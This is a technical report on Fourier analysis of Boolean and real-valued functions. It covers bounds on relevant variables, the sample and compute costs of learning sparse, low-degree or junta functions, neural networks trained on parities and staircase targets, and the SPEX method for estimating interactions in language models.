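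The proof only compares outputs whose inputs differ by one flip, so δ can be the smallest nonzero change from a single flip. This sometimes gives a much lower limit on the number of variables. For example, x₁ + 1.01x₂ has outputs ±2.01 and ±0.01. The smallest gap between them is 0.02, which gives a limit of 20,201 variables. But a single flip changes the output by at least 2, and setting δ = 2 lowers the limit to 2, which is the number of variables the function depends on.

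Filmus (2022), in *Junta threshold for low degree Boolean functions on the slice*, uses a different argument that depends on the number of possible outputs but not on their spacing. For each possible output a, the Boolean function that is 1 when f equals a and 0 otherwise is a polynomial in f. If the outputs are 0, 0.01 and 1, for example, the function for a = 1 is f · (f − 0.01)/0.99. With r possible outputs, each of these functions has degree at most (r − 1) · d, so the Boolean theorem applies to it.

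If f has these three outputs and degree 2, each of the new functions has degree at most 4 and therefore at most 32 relevant variables. Any two of them determine f, so f has at most 64 relevant variables, whereas the limit based on the gap is 40,000. For functions with many possible outputs, the gap gives the smaller limit. The sum of 1,000 inputs, for example, has 1,001 possible outputs, so this argument only guarantees that the new functions have degree at most 1,000.

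*On the number of relevant variables for discrete functions* (Potapov, 2024) studies functions with exactly three outputs, which it represents as the three complex cube roots of 1, all √3 apart. For two-valued inputs, the limit on the number of relevant variables is then d · 2ᵈ⁺¹/3, a third of what we get for the outputs 0, 1 and 2. Here d is the degree after relabelling the outputs, which can be higher than the original degree. For example, the sum of two inputs has three outputs and degree 1, but its degree after relabelling must be 2, because Potapov's limit allows only one variable at degree 1.

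### Counting only the influential inputs

Even if the gap is tiny, we can limit the number of inputs with a sizeable influence. Any real-valued function of degree d has total influence at most d · Var(f), so at most d · Var(f)/τ inputs can have influence τ or more. For degree 2, variance 4 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 800 inputs, whatever the gap. Flipping an input with influence 0.01 changes the output by 0.2 in root mean square.

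Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, makes a similar count for functions with outputs between 0 and 1 that never decrease when an input turns on. The paper defines an input's influence as the average change in output instead of the average squared change. The average of s inputs then has a total influence of 1 for any s. Biau calls limited total influence a soft version of sparsity because such a function can depend on every input and still be close to a junta.

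That last conclusion requires bounded outputs. If the function is the sum of 10,000 inputs, divided by 100, no input counts as influential at τ = 0.001, but together the inputs produce all of the variance.

### Outputs within a fixed range

Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006), in *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*, proved that many weak inputs can't produce much of the variance if the function has low degree and its outputs stay in a fixed range. Let f take values between −1 and +1, and suppose that the squared coefficients of its terms with more than k inputs add up to at most

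exp(−O(k² log k)/ε)

Then there is a function g that depends on at most 2^O(k)/ε² inputs such that the mean of (f − g)² is at most ε. Here O(k) means at most a fixed constant times k. If f has degree at most k, it has no terms of degree above k, so the theorem applies for every ε. In that case g can also have degree at most k, according to *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022), which uses the result to learn bounded functions from few samples.

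The average of n inputs depends on all of them. If we keep j of the inputs and drop the rest, the mean squared error is (n − j)/n². To keep this error at or below 0.001, we must keep 250 inputs when n is 500, which is the most that any n requires, and none when n is 1,000 or more.

For the sum divided by √n, the same calculation gives an error of (n − j)/n, so we must keep 99.9% of the inputs however many there are. This function always has variance 1, but its outputs reach √n, and Dinur and colleagues use it to show that their theorem needs bounded outputs.

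Their proof relies on many weak inputs sometimes adding up to a large output. For example, the sum of 10,000 inputs, each ±1, divided by 100 is at least 2 in size on about 5% of the settings. Dinur and colleagues prove a similar result for higher degrees. If a function of degree k has variance 1 and every influence is small enough, its output sometimes exceeds any given size t, with a probability that depends on t and k but not on the number of inputs. A bounded function can't exceed its bound, so its weak inputs must contribute little in total.

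*Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* gives a simpler way to construct g for functions of exact degree at most d, by keeping only the terms with coefficients above some cutoff. The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality limits how many such terms a bounded function of low degree can have. But the resulting limit on the number of inputs g uses is larger. For a root mean square error of r, it grows like 1/r²ᵈ, compared with 1/r⁴ in the theorem of Dinur and colleagues.

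The theorem applies only if any high-degree terms in f are extremely small. For example, suppose f is the average result of a majority vote when each vote is flipped with probability ¼ before counting. The flipping multiplies each coefficient c(S) of the majority vote by 2^(−|S|), so the squared coefficients of terms with more than ten inputs sum to less than 3 × 10⁻⁷. Even so, when there are many voters, no function of a small share of them comes close to f. Dinur and colleagues show that their condition on the high-degree terms is the best possible apart from the factor log k, which *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications* (2015) later removes.

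### Boolean functions with small high-degree terms

A Boolean function can have high degree even when its high-degree terms are small. For example, suppose a function returns x₁, except when ten other inputs are all true, when it returns −x₁. It has degree 11 and 11 relevant variables, but the coefficient of x₁ is 511/512, and the squares of all the other coefficients sum to about 0.0039. The function agrees with x₁ on 1,023 of every 1,024 input settings.

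The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem (2002) states that every Boolean function f that is close to degree 1 is also close to a function of at most one input. If the squared coefficients of the terms with two or more inputs sum to ε, then f is within Cε of a constant function, a single input or a negated input, where C doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

"Close" here means that the mean squared difference is small, as it does for bounded functions. For two functions with outputs 0 and 1, this difference is the share of settings on which they disagree, as Ihringer points out. With outputs −1 and +1, it is four times that share.

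A decision based on a degree-1 score need not be close to degree 1. In the majority vote of 101 people, the single-input terms account for only 64% of the sum of squared Fourier coefficients. The other 36% comes from interactions, so the theorem doesn't usefully apply. No single voter comes close to determining the result.

Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, extended the theorem to any degree d. Let ε be the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms with more than d inputs. If ε is below a threshold, then f disagrees with some junta on at most a fraction Cε of the input settings. The threshold and C depend on d but not on the number of inputs to f.

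When all settings are equally likely, their limit on the junta size is a constant times d · 3⁸ᵈ, far above the limit of 4.394 · 2ᵈ for functions of exact degree d. The threshold for ε is very small, at 3⁻⁸ᵈ divided by a constant. For degree 2, 3⁻⁸ᵈ is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

However, *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) notes that the junta size doesn't grow as we ask for a closer approximation, an important advantage over an earlier theorem by Bourgain. This lets us recover the exact limit. Let g be the junta and J the maximum size the theorem allows. Because g is a Boolean function of at most J inputs, each of its nonzero Fourier coefficients has size at least 2¹⁻ᴶ. As ε shrinks, f and g agree on more settings, so the total weight of g's terms above degree d shrinks too. Since J stays fixed, that weight eventually falls below the square of the smallest possible nonzero coefficient,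 at which point g can have no such terms. Therefore, if ε is small enough for the given degree, f is close to a Boolean function of degree at most d, which has at most 4.394 · 2ᵈ relevant variables.

Outputs may also be only approximately Boolean. *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (2017) covers real-valued functions of degree d whose outputs are close to some finite set in mean square. The proof splits such a function into nearly Boolean functions, one for each value in the set, as Filmus does, and applies the Kindler–Safra theorem to each. When each input is on half the time, this gives a junta of degree at most d whose outputs lie exactly in the set.

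All these approximations depend on how often each input is on. Kindler and Safra warn that a function can be close to a junta when inputs are on half the time but far from every junta when they are on less often. For example, the OR of 1,000 inputs is almost always true if each input is on half the time, so a constant approximates it very well. If each input is on with probability 0.0007, the OR is true about half the time, and reading a few inputs helps little in predicting it.

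### A fixed number of inputs switched on

So far, every combination of inputs could occur. Suppose instead that each input is 0 or 1 and exactly m of the n inputs are 1. Different polynomials can now agree on every allowed combination, so we define the degree of a function as the lowest degree of any polynomial that matches it on those combinations.

*Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas* (Filmus and Ihringer, 2018) proves that the theorem still holds if enough inputs are on and enough are off. There is a constant C such that, when exactly m of the n inputs are on and both m and n − m are at least Cᵈ, a Boolean function of degree d depends on no more inputs than it could without the restriction. For degree 1, having at least two inputs on and at least two off is enough, and the function then depends on at most one input.

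With exactly one input on, the theorem fails completely. Let cᵢ be the output when input i is the one that is on. Then

f = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₙbₙ

gives the right output at every allowed setting, so every function has degree at most 1. With 1,000 inputs, for example, b₁ + … + b₅₀₀ is a Boolean function that is 1 if the active input is among the first 500. To compute it, we must read at least 500 inputs. In the same way, when m is at most d, every function has degree at most d, because it is a sum of ANDs of m inputs, one for each allowed setting.

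The theorem also fails for m between d and 2d − 1. Divide some of the inputs into separate blocks of d inputs each, and let

f = AND(block 1) + AND(block 2) + … + AND(block ℓ)

Two fully active blocks require 2d active inputs. Since at most 2d − 1 inputs are active, at most one AND can be true, so f outputs only 0 and 1. Its degree stays at most d however many blocks we add, provided n is large enough to fit them.

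The same function works if the number of active inputs can vary but never exceeds 2d − 1. Suppose there are 1,000 features and at most five are active at once. A Boolean function of degree 3 can then depend on 999 of them, in 333 blocks of three, whereas without the restriction it can depend on at most 10.

Filmus proved that 2d is the exact threshold for this failure. If m is at least 2d and at least half the inputs are off, the number of relevant inputs has a limit that depends only on d. This limit can be higher than the one for unrestricted inputs. Ihringer describes a degree 2 function on eight inputs, four of them on, that depends on five inputs, while a degree 2 function on unrestricted inputs depends on at most four.

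To see how it works, arrange those five inputs in a circle. The output is true if two or three of them are on and all of those are next to each other. Let s be the number of the five that are on, and let e be the number of neighbouring pairs with both on. Because only three inputs lie outside the circle, s is between 1 and 4, and the output is

e − (s − 1)(s − 2)/2

Both parts have degree 2. For example, when s = 3, three inputs in a row give e = 2 and an output of 1, while any other arrangement gives e = 1 and an output of 0. If all five inputs were on or all five were off, the formula would give −1, so the function is Boolean only because of the restriction. According to Ihringer, the maximum is the same as for unrestricted inputs once the number of inputs that are off is large enough for the given degree.

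For functions with outputs 0, 1, …, a − 1, where a is more than two, Filmus's threshold rises from 2d to ad active inputs. It can't be lower, because with fewer than ad active inputs, at most a − 1 blocks can be complete, so the sum of block ANDs still takes only the allowed values.

If the outputs aren't evenly spaced, the threshold also depends on their exact values. For the outputs 0, 1 and 3, it is two active inputs at degree 1 and six at degree 2. Six is exact because of the function 3 − 2s + s(s − 1)/2, where s now counts how many of a large group of inputs are on. For s from 0 to 5, the function takes only allowed outputs (3, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 3), but at s = 6 it equals 6, which isn't allowed.

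The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem also changes when few inputs are on. Suppose exactly ten of 10,000 inputs are on, and a function is 1 when any of the first 100 is on and 0 otherwise. The function is 1 on about 10% of settings. It equals the sum of those 100 inputs unless two or more of them are on, which happens on only about 0.4% of settings, so it is very close to degree 1 but not nearly as close to any single input. Ihringer gives Filmus's version of the theorem, in which a sum of several inputs can replace the single input, and the number of inputs in the sum can grow as the share of active inputs falls.

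### Inputs with more than two values

When each input can take q values and every combination is allowed, the degree is the largest number of different inputs in any term of the polynomial, ignoring exponents.

We can bound the number of inputs a function depends on by writing each input in bits. An input with three values needs two bits, so a function of degree d becomes a function of bits with degree at most 2d. By Wellens's bound, this function depends on at most 4.394 · 4ᵈ bits, so the original function depends on at most that many inputs.

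In September 2026, Valyuzhenich proved a better limit for Boolean functions of degree d when q is at least 3. The number of relevant variables is at most

2q(q² + 4q + 1)/(q − 1)⁴ · qᵈ

The proof follows Chiarelli and colleagues' argument but uses powers of 1/q instead of powers of ½ as weights. The set of inputs to fix still needs at most 2d³ members for any q, so summing 2i³/qⁱ over all degrees i gives the factor in front of qᵈ.

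For q from 3 to 7, Valyuzhenich also proves smaller factors:

| Values per input | General factor | Improved factor | Factor for a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.25 | 2.854 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.26 | 1.749 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.263 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.994 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.814 | 0.17 |

The last column comes from a decision tree with q branches and a different variable at each node. At depth d, the tree has (qᵈ − 1)/(q − 1) variables, or about qᵈ/(q − 1) when d is large. For these values of q, the upper limit is still about five or six times the number of variables in the tree.

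An earlier bound by Valyuzhenich, dqᵈ⁺¹/(4(q − 1)), is lower than the new one at small degrees, which for three-valued inputs means up to degree 7. For three-valued inputs at degree 10, Valyuzhenich's bound is about 221,000 variables, the new bound is about 169,000, and the bound from writing the inputs in bits is 4.6 million.

For large q, the new general limit is close to 2qᵈ⁻¹, roughly twice the number of variables in the tree. Suppose each input is the word at one position in a text, chosen from 50,000 possible words. A Boolean function of degree 1 can depend on only one position, as with two-valued inputs. At degree 2, the maximum is between 50,001 and about 100,000 positions, so for shorter texts the theorem doesn't rule out that the function depends on every position.

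## How hard each kind of function is to recover or learn

Knowing that one of the three counts is small doesn't tell us which terms a function has or which input variables it depends on. Finding them takes evaluations of the function and computing time, and some functions need very few evaluations but a huge amount of computing. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes both requirements as central to the framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In that framework, a learner sees random inputs with their correct outputs and must produce, with high probability, a function that is rarely wrong. Valiant allows any distribution of inputs. Most results below assume that all inputs are equally likely, and some let the learner choose them.

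### Estimating every low-degree coefficient

The coefficient c(S) is the average of f(x) · χ(S) over all settings, so we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample. The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan estimates the coefficient of every product of at most d inputs from the same sample, then adds up the estimated terms.

Suppose f has degree at most d and outputs between −1 and +1, and let M be the number of products of at most d inputs. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error of the result is the sum of the squared errors in the M estimates. To keep the total below ε, it's enough to keep each squared error below ε/M. By a standard bound on sample averages, this takes about

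N = (2M/ε) · ln(2M/δ)

examples, with a chance of failure of at most δ. With 1,000 inputs and degree 2, M is 500,501. For a mean squared error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, N is about 1.8 billion.

If f outputs only −1 and +1, we can do much better. Every coefficient is then a whole multiple of 2¹⁻ᵈ, so an estimate that is off by less than 2⁻ᵈ rounds to the exact value. Recovering f exactly this way takes 2 · 4ᵈ · ln(2M/δ) examples, or about 590 in the same case.

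The computing time doesn't fall in the same way, because the algorithm still calculates M averages. At degree 5 with 1,000 inputs, about 72,000 examples are enough to determine a Boolean-valued function exactly, but the algorithm must calculate 8.3 trillion averages.

### Bounded functions and the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality

The rounding trick doesn't work for scores because their coefficients can be any size. For fixed accuracy, the general method needs examples in proportion to nᵈ log n. This was the best known bound for functions with outputs between −1 and +1 until 2021, when Iyer, Rao and colleagues reduced it to nᵈ⁻¹ log n. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) then reduced it to a constant times log n, with the constant depending on the degree, accuracy and confidence.

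Their method adds one step to the low-degree algorithm. After estimating every coefficient to within some error b, it drops those whose estimates are smaller than b(1 + √(d + 1)). The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality shows why this is safe. For every function of degree at most d,

Σ |c(S)|^(2d/(d+1)) ≤ (B · max |f|)^(2d/(d+1))

where B depends on d but not on the number of inputs.

At degree 1, the exponent and B are both 1. If each input is set so that its term has the same sign as the constant term, the output has absolute value Σ |c(S)|, so that sum can't exceed max |f|.

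We can follow the errors in this case. Suppose that max |f| is 1 and every estimate is within b of the truth.

- A term that we keep has a true coefficient of at least √2 · b. Because the coefficients' sizes sum to at most 1, there are at most 1/(√2 · b) such terms. Each adds at most b² to the mean squared error, for a total of at most 0.71b.
- A term that we drop has a coefficient smaller than 3.42b. The squares of these coefficients sum to at most 3.42b times the sum of their sizes, which is at most 3.42b.

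The total error is below 4.13b, however many inputs there are. The number of inputs, n, affects only how many examples we need to make all the estimates accurate at once, which grows as log n. For a million inputs, with the same accuracy and confidence as before, the method needs about 6.5 million examples, compared with 3.8 billion for the low-degree algorithm. For 1,000 inputs, the low-degree algorithm needs fewer examples, 2.4 million compared with 4.1 million.

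At degree 2 the exponent is 4/3, a case that Littlewood proved in 1930, and it approaches 2 as the degree rises. An exponent of 2 would give only Parseval's identity, which can't rule out that the small coefficients together make up most of the function. The number of examples in the theorem therefore grows quickly with the degree d, as 1/εᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by a constant that grows faster than exponentially with d.

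The outputs must also be bounded. The sum of n inputs divided by √n has n coefficients of size 1/√n, which the inequality allows because the function's largest output grows with n. For large n, a cutoff that didn't depend on n would drop every one of these coefficients.

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili show that log n is the right order if we need high confidence. In a sample of N examples, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example with probability 2⁻ᴺ, and then no method can distinguish the function x₁ from the function x₂. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) extends the method to inputs that take more than two values. The method still has to estimate every coefficient up to order d.

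### Halving the search space

If a function is sparse but may have high degree, there are too many coefficients to estimate each one. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which Kushilevitz and Mansour adapted for learning in the early 1990s, finds the large coefficients by ruling out whole groups of products at once. It splits all 2ⁿ products into those that contain x₁ and those that don't, and estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each group. It drops any group whose sum is too small, splits the remaining groups by whether the products contain x₂, and continues in the same way through the other variables.

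Take f = 0.6x₁x₂x₄ + 0.4x₃, which has 16 possible products:

| Divide by | Groups we keep (sum of squares) | Groups we drop (sum 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | with x₁ (0.36); without x₁ (0.16) | none |
| x₂ | with x₁ and x₂ (0.36); with neither (0.16) | with only x₁; with only x₂ |
| x₃ | with x₁ and x₂ but not x₃ (0.36); with only x₃ (0.16) | with all three; with none |
| x₄ | x₁x₂x₄ (0.36); x₃ (0.16) | x₁x₂; x₃x₄ |

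The search calculates 14 sums, which is little better than checking all 16 products. But each further input adds only four sums, while it doubles the number of products. For a function with two terms and 1,000 inputs, the search calculates at most 3,998 sums instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients.

We need pairs of evaluations to get a group's sum without knowing its coefficients. For the group with x₁, we pick the other inputs at random, multiply f by x₁ and average over both values of x₁. The 0.4x₃ term cancels, leaving 0.6x₂x₄, whose square is 0.36. This first sum is the influence of x₁. After several divisions, we compare settings that agree on all the inputs we haven't yet divided by. Random examples almost never contain such pairs, so the learner has to choose the inputs.

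By Parseval's identity, if a function's outputs lie between −1 and +1, at most 1/θ² groups at any stage have squared coefficients that sum to θ² or more, which limits how many groups the search has to split. For a Boolean-valued function with s ≥ 2 terms, every nonzero coefficient has size at least 2/s, so a search with that cutoff finds them all, in time polynomial in n and s. For a real-valued function, the search finds the coefficients above whatever cutoff our compute allows, but it could miss many smaller ones.

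### A small junta with nothing at low degree

Suppose the output is the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ and 996 other inputs have no effect. The junta size is 4 and the sparsity is 1, but the low-degree algorithm finds only zero coefficients if we stop at order 3. Nearly correct guesses don't help either, because a product with three of the four right inputs, such as x₁x₂x₃x₅, agrees with the output on exactly half of the settings, just like any other wrong product.

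A parity of four inputs out of 1,000 can be chosen in about 41 billion ways. Each random example rules out half of the wrong choices on average, so 45 examples leave only the right one more than 99% of the time. The difficulty is finding it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that any algorithm that uses only averages over the data, with a constant amount of error, needs a number of queries proportional to nᵏ to find a parity of k out of n inputs.

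A parity can be learned faster if the examples contain no errors. In 0/1 coding, a parity is a sum modulo 2, so each example gives a linear equation, and elimination can solve about 1,000 of them. This method fails if even a tiny share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe the learning time must then grow as n to a power proportional to k.

The problem becomes easy again if the learner can choose which points to evaluate. Flipping any of the parity's four relevant inputs always reverses the output, so evaluating one point and then flipping each of the 1,000 inputs in turn reveals the four with 1,001 evaluations. In any other Boolean-valued function with four relevant inputs, each of the four has influence at least an eighth. Flipping each of the 1,000 inputs at 100 random points will therefore almost certainly reveal all four, and takes 200,000 evaluations.

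So small junta size helps a lot if you can query the function on inputs you choose, but much less if you only have a dataset. Neural networks normally learn from a dataset.

### Training networks on sparse parities

Barak and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train small networks on parities of k inputs out of n. Their main experiments covered 15 network designs with up to 1,000 hidden units, n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 random examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Three other designs, including a simplified transformer, needed batches of at least 16 examples.

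The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. For most designs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. None of a million repeated runs succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the sudden rise came from a lucky guess in a random search.

A small case shows what happens instead. Take a parity of two out of five inputs, and a single unit that outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first training step changes the weight of xᵢ in proportion to the average of

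χ(S) · xᵢ · [the sum of the inputs is positive]

Multiplying the parity by xᵢ leaves one input if xᵢ belongs to the parity, and three if it doesn't. The average is half of a Fourier coefficient of the five-input majority vote, of order 1 in the first case and order 3 in the second. Those coefficients are 3/8 and −1/8, so the relevant weights change by 3/16 times the learning rate and the others by −1/16 times the learning rate. This separates the relevant weights from the others at the first step, although accuracy doesn't improve until much later.

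As the number of inputs n grows, this gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. The paper's theorem for ordinary two-layer networks therefore uses batches of about nᵏ examples, and it assumes starting weights of −1 and +1. In the experiments, training also succeeded with other starting weights and with batches of a single example, which the theorem doesn't explain. The exponent unexpectedly got worse for larger n.

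Sparsity couldn't predict the difficulty here, since every target had exactly one term. Degree and junta size both predicted it, but both equal k for a parity of k inputs, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

### Staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared targets that do separate the counts:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The functions x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ both have degree 3 and three relevant inputs. The second has more terms but is much easier to learn, because a network can detect x₁ first, then x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃. Abbe and colleagues call this a staircase. They proved that, in a certain limit of large width and small steps, two-layer networks can learn a function of n inputs from a number of examples proportional to n only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. Methods with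 fixed features, which only learn how to weight a list of quantities chosen beforehand, need at least a constant times n³ examples for either function.

In their main simulation, they added a fourth term, x₁x₂x₃x₄, and trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units on batches of 150 examples. Over ten runs, the network learned the terms in order of increasing degree, closely following the theoretical curves.

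Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, replaced the yes/no condition with a number, the leap. Order the terms so that the largest number of new inputs in any one step is as small as possible. That number is the leap. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last term adds four inputs. They conjecture that training takes about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1:

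| Target | Degree | Sparsity | Junta size | Leap | Conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | n² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | n |
| x₁x₂⋯x₁₄ | 14 | 1 | 14 | 14 | n¹³ |
| x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄ | 14 | 4 | 14 | 5 | n⁴ |

They trained a network of 300 hidden units on the last target, with 100 inputs. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus, and the stage lengths roughly matched the conjecture. With n = 100, n¹³ is 10²⁶ and n⁴ is 10⁸, so adding three terms to a parity of 14 inputs makes an infeasible training run feasible without changing the degree or the junta size.

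The conjecture is still mostly unproved. The 2023 paper proves a version for one class of functions with normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. One exception to the conjecture is the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which forms a staircase but stays the same when x₁ is swapped with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. In the 2022 paper's limit, the network can't break this symmetry, so it never learns the target.

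The 2022 theorem allows for such exceptions by covering "almost every" choice of coefficients for a given set of terms. This is a serious gap for this report's purposes, because there are only finitely many Boolean-valued functions of a given number of inputs, so their coefficients make up a zero share of all the possible real choices. For example, the majority vote of three has leap 1, but the theorem would still be true if networks failed to learn it. The negative half of the theorem has no such gap, so a Boolean-valued function without a staircase is hard to learn in this setting.

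### What a network does on inputs it never saw

If the training data leave out some combinations of inputs, many functions fit the data perfectly. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which of them training selects. Their example is the majority vote of three, with data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. The true function has degree 3, but

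½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

has degree 2 and gives the same output on all six settings in the data. On the two missing settings, the majority is −1, while this function gives +1 when x₃ is +1, and −3 when x₃ is −1. So it gets one decision wrong, and it isn't even Boolean-valued.

Training tends to find this function. More exactly, it tends towards the "min-degree interpolator", which fits the data and has the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients at the highest order, then at the next order, and so on. The paper proves this for three simple kinds of model, two of them linear networks, and finds the same tendency experimentally in transformers that can read all inputs at once. Degree therefore predicts the outcome here, whereas sparsity would favour the true majority, which has four terms, over the function above, which has five.

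The same tendency can leave a relevant input out of the learned function. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always +1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is then x₂ + x₃x₄, which omits x₁ and gives the negative of the target whenever x₁ is −1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that a min-degree interpolator fitted to short inputs never depends on the positions that only longer inputs use. A complete and correct list of the inputs that a network of this kind depends on can therefore omit an input that matters for the task.

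Abbe, Bengio and colleagues report that this tendency is weaker at very large learning rates and in the large-width setting of the staircase theorem. It can also fade when the target depends on many inputs, or when a transformer reads its inputs in order, as language models do.

### Transformers and sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. They measured sensitivity, the chance that flipping one randomly chosen input changes the output, which equals the total influence divided by n. A parity of all n inputs has sensitivity 1, a typical random function has about ½, and a parity of 4 inputs out of 40 has 0.1.

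In one experiment, they gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained transformers and LSTMs until the networks fitted every label. They used 20 such datasets and 100 runs per type of network. Sensitivity rose during training for both types, but the transformers ended up much less sensitive than the LSTMs. In another experiment, they trained both types on ten functions with few relevant inputs, with 10% noise in the labels. The transformers learned the functions almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the noise and did poorly on new examples.

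Total influence predicts these results better than sparsity does. The parity of all the inputs has only one Fourier term, but earlier studies repeatedly found that transformers struggle with it. Junta size fits the results as well as total influence, because a function with k relevant inputs has a total influence of at most k. To tell the two apart, we would need a target such as the AND of 40 inputs, where every input is relevant but the total influence is almost zero. But that target would be a poor test, because a network that always answered "false" would almost never be wrong.

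*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) puts the noise in the inputs instead of the labels. LSTMs again generally failed, but transformers now learned some functions and not others. The paper argues that the transformers' failures come from their bias towards low sensitivity, which had helped them with noisy labels. A plausible reason is that input noise shrinks the higher-order terms of the Fourier expansion most. If the labels come from the clean inputs and the network sees each input bit flipped with probability 0.1, the average label for a given noisy input has its terms of order k multiplied by 0.8ᵏ. A term of order 4 keeps only 41% of its size, so the data favour a simpler function than the true one.

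### Boolean tasks, real-valued networks

Two other papers from 2026 compare networks with methods that build an explicit logical circuit. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) gave networks part of a truth table to complete. Ordinary networks were about as accurate as the paper's circuit-based design, but only about 10% of the ordinary networks' hidden units took just two values over all the inputs, according to the abstract (the introduction implies nearer 20%).

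So the theorems about Boolean-valued functions can apply to a network's final decision without applying to most of the units that produce it.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) starts from small junta size instead. Its algorithm estimates each input's influence, finds a short logical formula in the most influential inputs, and repeats this on the remaining errors. On random functions with few relevant inputs, the algorithm beat ordinary training in several settings, including some with little data, but did worse in others. Its accuracy guarantee requires that the errors at each stage depend on at most log₂ n inputs and that the influences be clear enough to rank.

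The second requirement is hard to meet from random examples because the algorithm estimates influence from pairs of examples that differ in exactly one input. A million random examples with 40 inputs each contain only about 18 such pairs, fewer than one for every two inputs.

### From small tasks to large models

The training experiments of 2022 and 2023 used at most about 100 inputs and 14 relevant ones. The 2026 papers change the details but also use synthetic Boolean tasks. In these experiments, staircases were easier to learn than isolated high-order terms. I'd put more weight on that ordering than on any of the exponents, because Barak and colleagues saw theirs get worse within the range of sizes they tested.

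Weighting all input settings equally is a bigger problem than size. A parity is hard to learn because it has no correlation with any smaller product, which holds only if each input is −1 half the time. If three independent inputs are each −1 a tenth of the time, their parity has a correlation of about 0.45 with each one. The relevant inputs can then be identified from their order-1 correlations, because irrelevant inputs still have none. Features of ordinary text are mostly rare and often occur together, so a high-order interaction among them could be far easier to learn than these experiments suggest.

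Text may also supply the missing steps of a staircase, because a model learns many tasks at once and an easy task may share some inputs with a hard one. Barak and colleagues leave open how often real tasks, such as language processing or writing programs, contain problems that resemble parities. Answering that requires measurements on models trained on real tasks, since training on functions with known expansions can't settle it.

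## Measurements of interactions in language models

Researchers find out which interactions a language model has learned from real text by dividing one prompt into n parts, such as words or sentences, and masking some of them. Each part is either visible or masked, so the model's output is a function of n two-valued inputs and has a Fourier expansion. Researchers can also switch off internal parts of a network in the same way.

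The output is usually a score. It can be the number a film-review classifier computes for "positive" before any cutoff, or the probability a text-generating model assigns to its original answer given the masked prompt. Because these functions are real-valued, researchers have to measure or assume Fourier degree, Fourier sparsity and junta size separately.

### How SPEX finds a few terms among 2ⁿ

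*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) estimates Fourier expansions for texts of up to about 2,000 words. Earlier methods list every possible interaction up to some order d, roughly nᵈ of them for n inputs, and become impractical beyond about 20 inputs. SPEX avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few terms are large.

**Sorting terms into bins.** SPEX picks eight random masks and combines them in all 2⁸ = 256 ways. In each combination, an input's state switches once for every chosen mask that covers it. SPEX runs the model on all 256 combinations and computes the Fourier transform of the outputs, which gives 256 numbers, each the sum of the coefficients in one bin. A term's bin depends on whether each mask covers an odd or even number of its inputs, so two given terms share a bin with probability 1/256.

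If the function has 100 large terms, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large term in its bin. SPEX sorts the terms three times, with new random masks each time, which gives each large term about a 97% chance of being alone in its bin at least once.

The number in a bin shows how large the coefficient is, but not which inputs it belongs to. SPEX therefore runs the 256 masks again with a fixed set of inputs switched in each. This reverses a term's sign if the set contains an odd number of the term's inputs, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For the term x₂x₅, switching inputs 2 and 3 reverses the sign, while switching 2 and 5 doesn't.

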